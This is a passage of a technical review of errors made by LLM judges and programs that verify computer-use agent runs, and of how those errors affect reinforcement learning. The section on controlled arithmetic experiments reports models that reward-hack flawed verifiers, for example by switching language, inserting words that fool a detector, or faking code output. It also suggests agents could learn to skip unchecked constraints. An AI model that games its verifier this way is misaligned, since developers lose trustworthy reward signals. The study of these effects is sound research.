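Two judges can agree with the labels equally often and make opposite mistakes. Sun and colleagues built OSReward-Hard, a subset of 284 difficult runs, mostly ones their annotators had disagreed about. About 30 percent of these runs succeeded. Two of the judges agreed with the labels on exactly the same share of runs, shown here in percent.

| Judge | Agreement | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
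|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.0 | 36.9 | 37.2 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 22.7 | 69.8 | 53.8 |

GPT-5.2 rejected more than two thirds of the successful runs, but this lowered its agreement only slightly because few runs were successful. The best judge on this subset, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 69.7 percent agreement, and a judge that rejected every run would have matched that. On balanced accuracy, rejecting every run scores only 50 percent.

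The two error rates show the direction of the mistakes, but not their cause. Suppose three judges each assess 100 runs of the spreadsheet task, half of which succeeded, and each judge consistently makes one kind of mistake.

| Habit | Runs misjudged | Agreement | Kappa | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a PDF (transferred check) | 10 successful | 90% | 0.80 | 0% | 20% |
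| Ignores decimals (overlooked constraint) | 10 failed | 90% | 0.80 | 20% | 0% |
| Requires a bold header (unstated requirement) | 10 successful | 90% | 0.80 | 0% | 20% |

Agreement and kappa are the same for all three judges. The error rates distinguish the second judge from the others, but not the first from the third. A judge that misread ten screenshots could have the same scores as any of the three. Telling these judges apart requires reading their checks or testing them on runs designed to expose the differences.

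### Experts as the reference

Researchers measure a verifier's errors against labels they treat as correct, but every source of those labels has its own errors. For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, the actions and the agents' reasoning, and could inspect the website when the screenshots were not enough. They discussed ambiguous runs until they reached a clear label.

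None of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested in 2025 reached 70 percent precision. The best, GPT-4o with the final page supplied as text, accepted 83.1 percent of the successful runs, but its precision was 69.8 percent, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted were failures. Lù and colleagues made precision their main measure because an agent trained to imitate the accepted runs would learn from the failures too.

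That precision makes the judge sound worse at rejecting failed runs than it was, because the experts labelled only about 27 percent of all 1,302 runs successful. If that share was similar in the 1,106 runs used for testing, the judge accepted only about 14 percent of the failed runs. Its precision would be about 86 percent with the same error rates on a set where half the runs succeed. Precision also varied by type of task: it was 94.6 percent on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in business software, and 63.0 percent on VisualWebArena.

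Lù and colleagues also read a sample of the errors and described four common kinds. One is missed instruction details, though their example may be an error about evidence rather than an overlooked constraint. The user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box, and the agent stopped after putting it in the cart. The judge said the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal, so it apparently knew that the task required a purchase but was wrong about whether one had happened.

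An example classified under "misunderstood actions" fits the definition better. The user asked for the shortest travel time by car between two places in Pittsburgh. The agent found the time but reported the task as impossible, and the judge accepted the run because the time had appeared on the screen. The judge had the evidence but failed to enforce the requirement to answer the user.

Expert labels are open to dispute. The 89.3 percent agreement between AgentRewardBench annotators comes from the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena, the only runs that a second expert labelled. The other runs have one annotator's label, except for ambiguous ones that the team discussed. A later re-examination of 30 successful runs suggests that some labels were too lenient.

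### Programs as the reference

Many benchmarks check runs with a program instead of experts. A program gives the same verdict each time it checks a given run and costs almost nothing to use, but it can reject valid runs. In one WebArena task, the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The program requires the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it fails an agent that gives this answer in a full sentence.

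The programs in AgentRewardBench had a precision of 83.8 percent when measured against the experts, but they accepted only 55.9 percent of the successful runs. A judge that agreed with the experts on every run would therefore look too lenient when scored against the programs. Its precision would be only 55.9 percent, because the programs reject the other 44.1 percent of the runs it rightly accepts.

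The same problem affects Sun and colleagues' comparison of eight judges with OSWorld's checking programs. In 88 percent of the disagreements, the judge accepted a run that the program rejected. Sun and colleagues count these as false acceptances and attribute them to the judges' leniency, which also appears in their human-labelled data. But they acknowledge that the programs are imperfect, so some of the disagreements may be the programs' mistakes.

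Errors in the reference can also change which agent looks better. This table shows the four agents' success rates (in percent) on WebArena according to the experts, the GPT-4o judge and the checking programs.

| Agent | Experts | Judge | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

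The experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, but the judge and the programs both scored Qwen2.5-VL higher. The judge overestimated GPT-4o by about eight points and Qwen2.5-VL by 19, so subtracting the same amount from both scores would not correct the ranking. The percentages imply about 78 tasks per agent, so the experts' nine-point gap is a difference of seven runs.

A checking program can use a language model for the parts that need flexibility. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *GAIA2*, describe a verifier of this kind for tasks on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps. For each task, human annotators write an oracle, the shortest sequence of changes that solves it. The verifier ignores actions that only read information, such as searching the inbox, and tries to match each change in the oracle to one the agent made. It compares identifiers exactly, so a reply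 must go to the right email, but it uses a language model to decide whether a message's text is equivalent to the oracle's. It also checks the order of actions that depend on each other, and checks timing when the task specifies it.

Froger and colleagues used 450 hand-labelled runs to compare the ARE Verifier, named after their Agents Research Environments platform, with a language model judging alone.

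| Verifier | Agreement | Precision | Successful runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| ARE Verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

If agreement means the share of verdicts that matched the labels, these figures imply that about 30 percent of the runs succeeded and that the language model alone accepted roughly a third of the failed runs. The oracle gives the ARE Verifier a large advantage because a person has already worked out what the task requires.

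The verifier still adds some requirements. It assumes that no two changes are equivalent, so if the oracle sends a message through one app and the agent uses another, the run fails. This is fair only if the task made clear which app to use, and Froger and colleagues rely on their annotators to write tasks that do. The agent must also make the same number of each kind of change as the oracle, so an agent that puts a calendar entry in the wrong place and then corrects it can fail even though the calendar ends up right. Froger and colleagues see this strictness as useful for safety, but it might not matter to a user who only looks at the calendar.

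The verifier makes the opposite compromise on timing. If the instruction sets a three-minute delay, the verifier accepts an action from five seconds early to 25 seconds late. This tolerance keeps it from rejecting agents for small delays, but it also means that a run 20 seconds late passes even if the user wrote "exactly".

### CUAVerifierBench: labels before and after the verdict

Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench to test verifiers on outcome and process. It has two sets of runs, all by the web agent Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled the 140 runs in the internal set. Annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled the other 106, with two people on each run and a third to break ties.

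The table shows the results for outcome. Each pair gives the false acceptance rate first and the false rejection rate second.

| Verifier | Model | Internal errors | Internal kappa | Browserbase errors | Browserbase kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.45 / 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.12 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 / 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 / 0.18 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 / 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.12 | 0.26 |
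| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 / 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 / 0.31 | 0.58 |

The first two rows show the trade-off described earlier, where WebVoyager's judge became much stricter with GPT-5.2. In WebJudge, the newer model lowered kappa on the internal set because it rejected more than half of the successful runs. The Universal Verifier also used GPT-5.2 but had lower error rates of both kinds than WebVoyager's judge, so the verifier's design matters there. It still rejected about a third of the successful runs in each set.

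These samples are small. The published rates imply about 59 failed runs in the internal set, so even a verifier that accepted none of them could have an underlying false acceptance rate of up to 5 percent. In the Browserbase set, only about 17 runs count as successful, so changing one verdict moves the false rejection rate by six percentage points.

As described earlier, the Browserbase annotators judged each run before and after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict. In the first, blind stage they already had its list of checks, without the scores. In the second, informed stage they stated whether they agreed with its verdict and scores. Rosset and colleagues report three values of kappa for the verifier's outcome verdicts on this set, and the differences come from the labels and from the verdicts used:

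- 0.39 compares the verifier with the blind labels;
- 0.63 compares it with the informed labels;
- 0.58, the value in the main table, also uses the informed labels but averages three independent runs of the verifier.

The counts behind the first two values can be reconstructed from the published rates.

| | Blind labels | Informed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Runs labelled successful | 29 | 17 |
| Successful runs the verifier accepted | 11 | 11 |
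| Successful runs the verifier rejected | 18 | 6 |
| Failed runs the verifier accepted | 4 | 4 |

The verifier accepted 15 runs in both columns. Kappa rose from 0.39 to 0.63 because the number of runs labelled successful fell by 12, and the verifier's apparent false rejections fell by the same number.

Some of this change may come from annotators deferring to a detailed verdict rather than noticing failures they had missed. Deference matters most for unstated requirements. If a verifier rejects a run for lacking a link the task didn't ask for, and its reasons persuade the annotators, the informed label will repeat the verifier's mistake and the false rejection won't be counted.

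Even the blind labels are not fully independent, because the annotators saw the verifier's checks. They could reject a run because of an unnecessary check, or overlook a constraint because its check was missing. A cleaner design would give annotators only the instruction and the run, then have another group relabel the disputed runs without seeing any verdict. Showing some annotators a deliberately wrong verdict, with equally detailed reasons, would measure how often they defer to it.

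Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. They compare the verifier's kappa of 0.58 with the kappa between annotators, measured on the 103 runs that had two raters.

| Agreement between two annotators | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, share of runs | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Outcome, kappa | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Process, share of runs | 72.8% | 72.8% |
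| Process, kappa | 0.45 | 0.40 |

After seeing the verdict, the annotators agreed more often on outcome, but their kappa fell. They labelled fewer runs successful, which made agreement by chance more likely, and kappa subtracts chance agreement.

The conclusion is weaker on the blind labels. The verifier matched 79 percent of them, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other, but its kappa was 0.39 and theirs was 0.57. It reached 79 percent largely by rejecting most runs in a set where most had failed. The comparison is not exact, because the verifier was measured against a combined label and the annotators against each other.

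The informed labels also affect the comparison with WebVoyager and WebJudge in the Browserbase results. Annotators saw only the Universal Verifier's conclusions, so the labels could move only towards that verifier. The internal set doesn't have this problem, but Rosset and colleagues used it to compare successive versions of their verifier during development, so it isn't a test on new data. The blind kappa of 0.39 avoids both problems, but they don't report the other verifiers' results on the blind labels.

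### Correcting a success rate for known errors

A benchmark score based on an imperfect verifier can still be useful if its error rates are known. Let a be the share of runs the verifier accepts and p the true share of successes. The accepted runs are the successes it recognises plus the failures it lets through:

a = p × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − p) × false acceptance rate

Solving for p gives

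p = (a − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate).

On WebTailBench, the benchmark that supplied the internal set, Fara-7B succeeded on 39.6 percent of tasks according to the benchmark's own verifier and 23.2 percent according to the Universal Verifier. With the internal error rates of 0.01 and 0.32, the formula gives a success rate of (0.232 − 0.01) / 0.67, or about 33 percent.

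The estimate depends on the error rates being the same across the whole benchmark, which is doubtful. The published rates imply that 58 percent of the internal runs were successful, far more than any of these estimates for the whole benchmark, so those runs may not be typical. The formula also can't be used to identify which runs the verifier misjudged, so it doesn't help when each verdict serves as a reward.

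### OSReward's error categories

Sun and colleagues also sorted each error by what had gone wrong. Their human labelling was unusually careful. Three annotators independently labelled 1,128 runs, and all three agreed on 75 percent of them. Two senior reviewers examined the rest together, and the team dropped 109 runs that still had quality problems, leaving 1,019.

The labels follow one strict rule that few users would state. A run counts as a failure if the agent answers correctly from its own knowledge without checking the answer in the software. The judges' prompt includes the same rule, so a judge would be marked wrong for accepting such an answer on the grounds that the user only wanted it to be correct.

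A language model assigned each incorrect verdict to one of six categories, and people checked the assignments. Accepting an incomplete task as complete accounted for two thirds of all errors and at least 48 percent of each judge's errors. The other shares in the table are calculated from the overall ratio of three wrong acceptances to one wrong rejection, so they are approximate and cover groups of categories.

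| Category | What happened | Share | Closest of the three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task incomplete | The agent stopped short of the goal and the judge accepted the run | About 67% | Overlooked constraint, if the judge did not test the missing part |
| Wrong action | The agent used the wrong target or operation, but the record looked plausible | About 8%, together with the next | Overlooked constraint, if the instruction named the target |
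| Error suppressed | Something went wrong and left no trace in the final screens or the agent's closing account | See above | None, because the evidence was missing |
| Strict on path | The judge penalised an unexpected route to the goal | About 25%, together with the next two | Unstated requirement, or a transferred check if the route came from another task |
| Strict on deviation | The judge treated detours or redundant steps as failure | See above | Unstated requirement |
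| Ambiguous completion | The final state did not visibly confirm success, so the judge refused it | See above | Usually none, because the evidence was unclear |

The first category mixes overlooked constraints with errors about evidence. If a user asks an agent to edit a file and send it to a colleague, and the agent only edits it, the judge may have overlooked the request to send it or accepted the agent's claim that it had. The two-thirds share is therefore an upper limit on the overlooked constraints in this category, and the true figure could be much lower.

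Ambiguous completion also covers two different problems. Sometimes the judge lacks evidence, as when nothing on the screen shows whether the agent saved a file that the user needed saved. In other cases the judge adds a requirement, such as a confirmation message when the result is already visible.

Transferred checks have no category of their own, because identifying one requires knowing where the check came from. Demands for extra information, such as a ticket price or a link, don't fit well either, because the three categories of wrong rejection cover the route, the detours and the visible end state, not the content of the answer. The judges in this study had no written rubric, so such demands may have been rarer, or the labelling model may have put them in the nearest category.

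### Changing a run on purpose

Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork about why a judge errs by taking a run whose correct verdict is known and changing one thing. The change may leave the run correct or make it wrong. If the judge's verdict on the changed run is incorrect, the change indicates what the judge mishandled.

Froger and colleagues test the ARE Verifier by changing the oracle, which solves the task by definition, in ways they know either keep it valid or break it. They submit both the original and the changed version to the verifier. Judging by the verifier's rules, such a test could swap two messages that don't depend on each other, or add extra searches, since the verifier ignores actions that only read information. The verifier should still accept the run after either change. A reply to the wrong email should make it reject the run.

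These tests all start from the oracle, so they provide little evidence about how the verifier judges solutions that take a different approach. For example, someone would have to think of sending a message through another suitable app before they could test the verifier on it. Yin and colleagues covered more of these cases by testing model-written programs on different valid solutions as well as cosmetic variations.

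Results should also be reported separately for each kind of change, because a high average can hide a systematic fault. Suppose a test uses 20 kinds of harmless change, with ten examples of each. A judge that rejects all ten examples of one kind and judges the rest correctly scores 95 percent overall, but it would penalise every agent that habitually makes that kind of change.

In the spreadsheet example, the test for each of the three errors starts with a run in which cells B2 to B20 on sheet Q3 correctly show euros without decimals.

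| Version of the run | Correct verdict | Error suggested by the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No PDF, although an example in the prompt required one | Success | Transferred check |
| Cell B20 still in dollars | Failure | Overlooked constraint |
| Header row in plain type instead of bold | Success | Unstated requirement |

To test for transferred checks, the tester removes from a run whatever the borrowed check looks for and leaves everything the instruction requires. If the judge rejects the run, it has applied an unnecessary check. To find out where the check came from, the tester changes the example, memory or rule in the prompt and has the judge evaluate the same run again, as in the experiments described earlier.

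To measure overlooked constraints, the tester breaks one stated requirement at a time. The spreadsheet instruction needs at least four broken versions: one with the wrong sheet, one with a missed cell, one with the wrong currency and one with unwanted decimals. A single version with all four errors would be a poor test, because a judge could reject it after detecting only the wrong currency. The tester should also vary the position of the missed cell, in case the judge checks only a sample of the range.

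The tester can also keep the run and change the instruction. If the new instruction asks for pounds, the run that shows euros is now a failure. If a judge read the euro signs correctly the first time and still accepts the run, it is probably ignoring the currency, because the screenshots are the same. This method needs no new screenshots, so it works with old recordings. It works less well when the new instruction extends the scope beyond what was recorded, such as to cells that never appeared on screen.

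Unstated requirements are harder to test for because no one can list every requirement a judge might invent. A tester can start with the reasons judges give for rejecting good runs, then produce correct runs that lack each thing the judges demanded. Successful runs by several agents also help because they vary in ways one tester might not think of. The tester should exclude changes whose effect is disputed, such as leaving the workbook unsaved.

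Edited runs must remain consistent, or the judge may rightly flag the contradiction. For example, the record contradicts itself if a tester changes the final spreadsheet but not the agent's earlier screenshots and comments. If the software can be reset to the same starting state, it is safer to replay the run with one action changed and record the new screens. Froger and colleagues' simulated phone allows this because it behaves the same way each time when the starting state and random seed are fixed.

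Judges also change their verdicts when the run stays the same. When Sun and colleagues gave judges the same input again with some randomness in the output, 6 to 9 percent of verdicts changed. Rosset and colleagues saw their verifier's kappa vary between 0.64 and 0.71 with identical prompts. A perturbation test therefore needs a control in which the judge sees the unchanged run again. If harmless edits change 12 percent of verdicts and repetition alone changes 7 percent, the edits account for only about 5 percentage points.

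## What do these errors do to an agent trained on the verdicts?

In reinforcement learning the verdict is the reward, so a wrong verdict changes how the agent behaves from then on, whereas on a benchmark it changes only the score. The damage depends more on whether the agent can learn to cause the verifier's mistakes than on how often the verifier is wrong.

### From verdicts to a learning signal

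A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several runs of the same task. Wang and colleagues used eight runs per task to train an agent. The verifier gives each run a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then calculates each run's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the run's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes the actions in runs with a positive advantage more likely and the actions in runs with a negative advantage less likely.

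If two of eight runs pass, the average reward is 0.25. Before the division, each passing run gets +0.75 and each failing run −0.25. If all eight get the same verdict, every run equals the average and the agent learns nothing from that task.

Now suppose the verifier makes mistakes at fixed rates. Let s be the share of runs that truly succeed, FA the false acceptance rate and FR the false rejection rate. A successful run earns 1 − FR on average and a failed run earns FA, so the group's average reward is

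b = s × (1 − FR) + (1 − s) × FA.

Subtracting b gives the average signal for each kind of run:

- Successful run: (1 − FR) − b = (1 − s) × J
- Failed run: FA − b = −s × J

where J = 1 − FA − FR. A perfect verifier has a J of 1 and gives signals of 1 − s and −s, so the errors shrink both signals by the same factor. Statisticians call J Youden's index. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so a judge with a balanced accuracy of 77.5 percent has a J of 0.55.

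In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled the effect over a whole course of training. In their model, the agent improves if J is positive, drifts without direction if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. As long as J is positive, errors slow the learning but don't change where it ends. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. They also trained a small Qwen model to write Python while corrupting the verdicts at random. Its accuracy on problems outside the training set rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

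### The judges from CUAVerifierBench

Each judge's J comes from the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured against human labels. The last two columns use Rad and colleagues' equations and the internal rates to estimate how fast an agent would learn compared with one trained on a perfect verifier's verdicts.

| Judge | Model | J, internal set | J, Browserbase set | Speed if half the runs succeed | Speed if one in ten succeeds |
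|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The newer model raised J for WebVoyager's judge because false acceptances fell more than false rejections rose. For WebJudge, false rejections rose more than false acceptances fell, so J dropped from 0.45 to 0.36. A developer who looked only at false acceptances would have seen an improvement in both cases.

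The speeds differ from J because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and errors change that too. The relative speed is

J × √(s(1 − s)) / √(b(1 − b)).

On hard tasks, this correction works against lenient judges. When nine runs in ten fail, even a moderate false acceptance rate adds enough undeserved rewards to the group that the few real successes stand out less. WebJudge's upgrade slows learning when half the runs succeed but slightly speeds it up when only one in ten does. Which judge is better for training therefore depends partly on how good the agent already is.

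An experiment by Rad and colleagues also suggests that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports the experiment's results for a J of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when the verdicts were correct. The theory predicts the same final result in all three cases, but it allows unlimited training. With a fixed budget, these errors leave the developer with a worse agent.

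Even random errors don't always follow the formula. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions in a mathematics training set. A Qwen model still reached 72.02 percent on a standard test, compared with 75.85 percent without the errors. A Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30 percent, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the formula predicts slower learning, not collapse.

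### Random and systematic errors

The derivation of J assumes that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the run truly succeeded. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) makes the same assumption, treating each verdict as the true one flipped with a fixed probability, and also assumes that J is positive. Such errors are random. A systematic error also depends on some feature of the task or the run, such as whether the agent exported a PDF. An agent can learn to export PDFs if that makes a failed run more likely to pass, but it can't learn to trigger random errors.

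Transferred checks, overlooked constraints and unstated requirements are all systematic errors in this sense. Of the three invented spreadsheet judges in the previous section, one required a PDF, one ignored decimals and one required a bold header. Each had a J of 0.80, so the formula predicts the same slight delay for all three.

An agent trained by the bold-header judge can learn to make every header bold, which stops the false rejections and raises J to 1. The judge that ignores decimals never penalizes them, so training removes the agent's other mistakes but not this one. Eventually the only failed runs left are those with decimals, and the judge accepts all of them. Although the judge hasn't changed, its false acceptance rate has risen from 20 to 100 percent and its J has fallen to zero.

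Errors can also cluster by task, which an average hides. In the study by Yin and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's checking programs had an overall J of 0.62, which on its own suggests somewhat slower learning on every task. But in further sets that the model wrote, about a third of the programs rejected every solution, while more than half accepted every valid one. An agent trained on such programs could learn at close to full speed on many tasks but would learn nothing on about a third of them, however long it trained.

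### Controlled experiments on arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of systematic errors by adding them to a verifier that was otherwise always right. They used arithmetic problems, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, rather than agent runs. A program can calculate the answers, so they could track the model's true accuracy while training it on faulty verdicts.

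They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 problems and sampled four answers per problem. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20 percent accuracy and reached about 90 percent when trained with a correct verifier.

| Error built into the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random flips at moderate rates | Delayed |
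| Rejects correct answers that use a common format | Delayed |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Delayed for longer |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Levelled off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levelled off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapsed |

The models recovered from the false rejections by learning to avoid what triggered them. Under the rule against English, the verifier at first rejected nearly every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that misled the language detector. Accuracy rose in both cases, but each model had acquired a habit that no user wanted.

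False acceptances did more damage. A verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all answers to a problem then got the same reward, so the model had little to learn from. Its accuracy stopped rising but didn't fall, since learning to give close answers doesn't conflict with learning to give correct ones.

The two keywords had different effects because the models learned a way of answering along with the word. With "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then solved the problem mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote code-like text followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 percent for "Certainly", 0.6 percent for "python" and 85.6 percent for correct verdicts.

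To predict which outcome a trigger would cause, Egashira and colleagues measured its conditional advantage. They took all the answers containing the trigger and averaged the advantages those answers would have had under a perfect verifier. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They then repeated the training with many different three-token phrases as triggers:

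- Common phrases with a negative value led to collapse.
- Common phrases with a positive value usually made accuracy level off.
- Rare phrases with a positive value could spread during training, with the same result.
- Rare phrases with a negative value became rarer and did no harm.

The verifier's error rate at the start of training poorly predicted the quality of the trained model. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted wrong answers by allowing only those on one side of the correct value. This verifier wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start than the one with the full range, yet it produced a worse model, especially with OLMo. The one-sided range probably pushed the model toward systematically high or low answers.

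These experiments show what a consistent error can do, but they used small models, simple problems and one deliberate fault at a time. Real verifiers make several kinds of error at once, and an agent may never find the ones that would raise its reward. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete tests for short Python problems raised the training reward by 8.37 points without affecting accuracy on new problems. False rejections by real checkers can also do lasting harm. In another study, a model trained with a rule-based answer checker scored 51.82, compared with 54.46 after researchers corrected the checker's false rejections.

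Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's effect depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. In several of the studies they review, models exploited a verifier during training.

### What each error would teach an agent

None of these experiments used the three errors at issue here, so what they would teach an agent is a matter of inference.

If a judge adds a borrowed PDF check to the correct checks, an agent will probably learn to format the cells and then export a PDF. The extra export may do little harm on a short task, but agents often have a limited number of steps (30 in Wang and colleagues' training), so it could leave a longer task unfinished. If the agent never exports a PDF in its runs, the judge will reject all of them, including the correct ones, and the agent will learn nothing from the task.

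A borrowed check that *replaces* the correct ones works like a keyword that guarantees a reward. If the runs that export a PDF are usually the careful ones, performance may level off, as with the keyword "Certainly". If the agent tends to export a PDF instead of formatting the cells, training would reinforce the wrong work, as with the keyword "python". The agent might also do the same in other spreadsheet tasks.

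If the judge overlooks a constraint, the agent would learn to treat that part of the instruction as optional. For example, if the judge checks only the first rows of a table, an agent that fills in only those rows gets the same reward as one that completes the table. Training could favour the incomplete version, because a shorter run is less likely to reach the step limit or go wrong on something the judge does check. The developer would still see the reward rise. Something similar happened in the rubric-based study of written answers, where the weak verifier credited more and more unmet criteria as training went on.

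A tolerance can shift behaviour in the same way. Froger and colleagues designed their verifier to be used in training, and it accepts a delayed action if it happens between five seconds early and 25 seconds late. An agent whose timing varies evenly around its target would get the most reward by aiming for ten seconds late, the middle of that window, even though the instruction didn't ask for the extra delay. This resembles the one-sided range in the arithmetic experiments, although a ten-second shift would rarely matter to a user.

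Unstated requirements would teach an agent to do more than the user asked. Some of the extra work, such as adding links and street addresses, only makes the reply longer, but some can cause harm, such as saving over a file the user wanted to keep. An agent that can't meet an unstated requirement, perhaps because the website doesn't show the information, would get no reward for correct runs.

The effect also depends on how consistent the judge is. A more consistent judge is usually preferable, but its mistakes are easier for an agent to learn. If the judge writes one rubric per task and applies it to every run, the runs that happen to meet an invented requirement score higher. If it writes new checks for each run, it may require a link in one and a price breakdown in the next. No single habit would reliably pass these checks, so the errors would be closer to random and would mainly slow learning.

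### An agent trained with VeriCUA

Gupta and Joshi found no study of verifier errors that trained agents on an agentic verifier's verdicts. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence from such training. They trained the same agent, based on Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, with three sources of reward, keeping the tasks, the number of runs and the other settings the same. The rewards came from VeriCUA with its untrained judge, VeriCUA with its trained judge, and ZeroGUI, which judges only the recorded screenshots.

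The agent trained on 206 single-application OSWorld tasks. Wang and colleagues then tested it on those tasks and on 74 others that involve several applications. The table shows how many tasks it solved at least once in four attempts, calculated from the published percentages.

| Source of reward | All 280 tasks | 206 training tasks | 74 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent before training) | 123 (43.93%) | 110 | 13 (17.57%) |
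| ZeroGUI | 127 (45.36%) | 112 | 15 (20.27%) |
| VeriCUA, untrained judge | 128 (45.71%) | 113 | 15 (20.27%) |
| VeriCUA, trained judge | 132 (47.14%) | 115 | 17 (22.97%) |

The trained judge produced the best agent on both sets, but the differences are small. Its agent solved four more tasks than the untrained judge's agent, two of them in the held-out set. Chance in training or testing could explain that gap. The trained judge had also learned from 280 OSWorld tasks, probably the same 280, so its verdicts may have been better here than they would be on unfamiliar tasks.

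Wang and colleagues compared both judges' verdicts with the benchmark's checking programs while the agent was training.

| During the agent's training | Untrained judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the programs | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| False rejection rate | 10.0% | 4.6% |
| Verdicts left unresolved | 1.9% | 0.4% |

The trained judge's lead in agreement narrowed from 4.2 points in the first half of training to 3.2 in the second. With fewer false rejections, more of the agent's correct runs earned a reward, which could explain part of the better result. But the trained judge also differed in its other errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false rejections.

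Wang and colleagues don't report a false acceptance rate, so J can't be calculated directly. The trained judge disagreed with the programs on 18.6 percent of verdicts. False rejections account for at most 4.6 points of that and unresolved verdicts for 0.4, so at least 13.6 points are false acceptances. If 40 percent of the runs succeeded, for example, the judge accepted more than a quarter of the failed ones, and its J was a little under 0.7. The programs may be wrong in some of these disagreements.

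A judge's rate of agreement with the programs does not by itself predict whether training will help. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, training with judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. But Wang and colleagues' agent solved five more tasks after training with a judge that agreed with the programs only 77.8 percent of the time. The two studies used different tasks and models, but their results are easier to reconcile if the judges also made different kinds of errors. Wang and colleagues did not sort the false acceptances by cause, so their agent may have learned to ignore some constraints even as it solved more tasks.

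## Which remedies reduce these errors, and at what cost?

Researchers have tried to improve verifiers at every stage, from writing the checks to combining several verdicts. Most measured how often the verdicts matched trusted labels but didn't count the three errors separately, so we have to infer which error a remedy reduces from how it works.

### Writing the rubric before seeing the run

The Universal Verifier's rubric design is mainly meant to keep out requirements nobody stated. Under its prompt, the model must base every criterion on what the task needs and must not grade information the user didn't ask for. Writing the rubric from the instruction alone also helps prevent overlooked constraints. In early versions by Rosset and colleagues, a model that saw the run first tended to write lenient criteria.

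Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. In one task, the user asks for the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights from Singapore to Langkawi and back on set dates, or to be told if there are none. The rubric gives two points for running the search, seven for finding out whether direct flights exist, and four for reporting the price. The verifier counts the last four points only if a flight exists, so an agent that correctly reports no flights gets 9 out of 9. If those four points always counted, the agent would get at most 9 out of 13, or 0.69, which is below the pass mark of 0.8.

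The verifier also grades each criterion on its own, so that it doesn't deduct points repeatedly for one mistake. In another task, the agent had to find the net worth of the member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. The verifier deducted points for the choice but not for the next step, looking up the chosen singer's net worth. This makes the process score fairer, but a run with a wrong answer can still get a high process score, so the developer needs the separate outcome verdict to detect the error.

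The low false acceptance rates reported earlier are for the whole system, which also changes how the verifier selects screenshots and looks for side effects. Rosset and colleagues estimate that rubric design produced about half the gain, but they call this estimate anecdotal. Their experiments swap models without removing individual rules, though they do allow comparisons between different verifiers running on the same model. The table shows outcome results on the 140 internal runs.

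| Model that scores the run | Verifier | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | Universal Verifier | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
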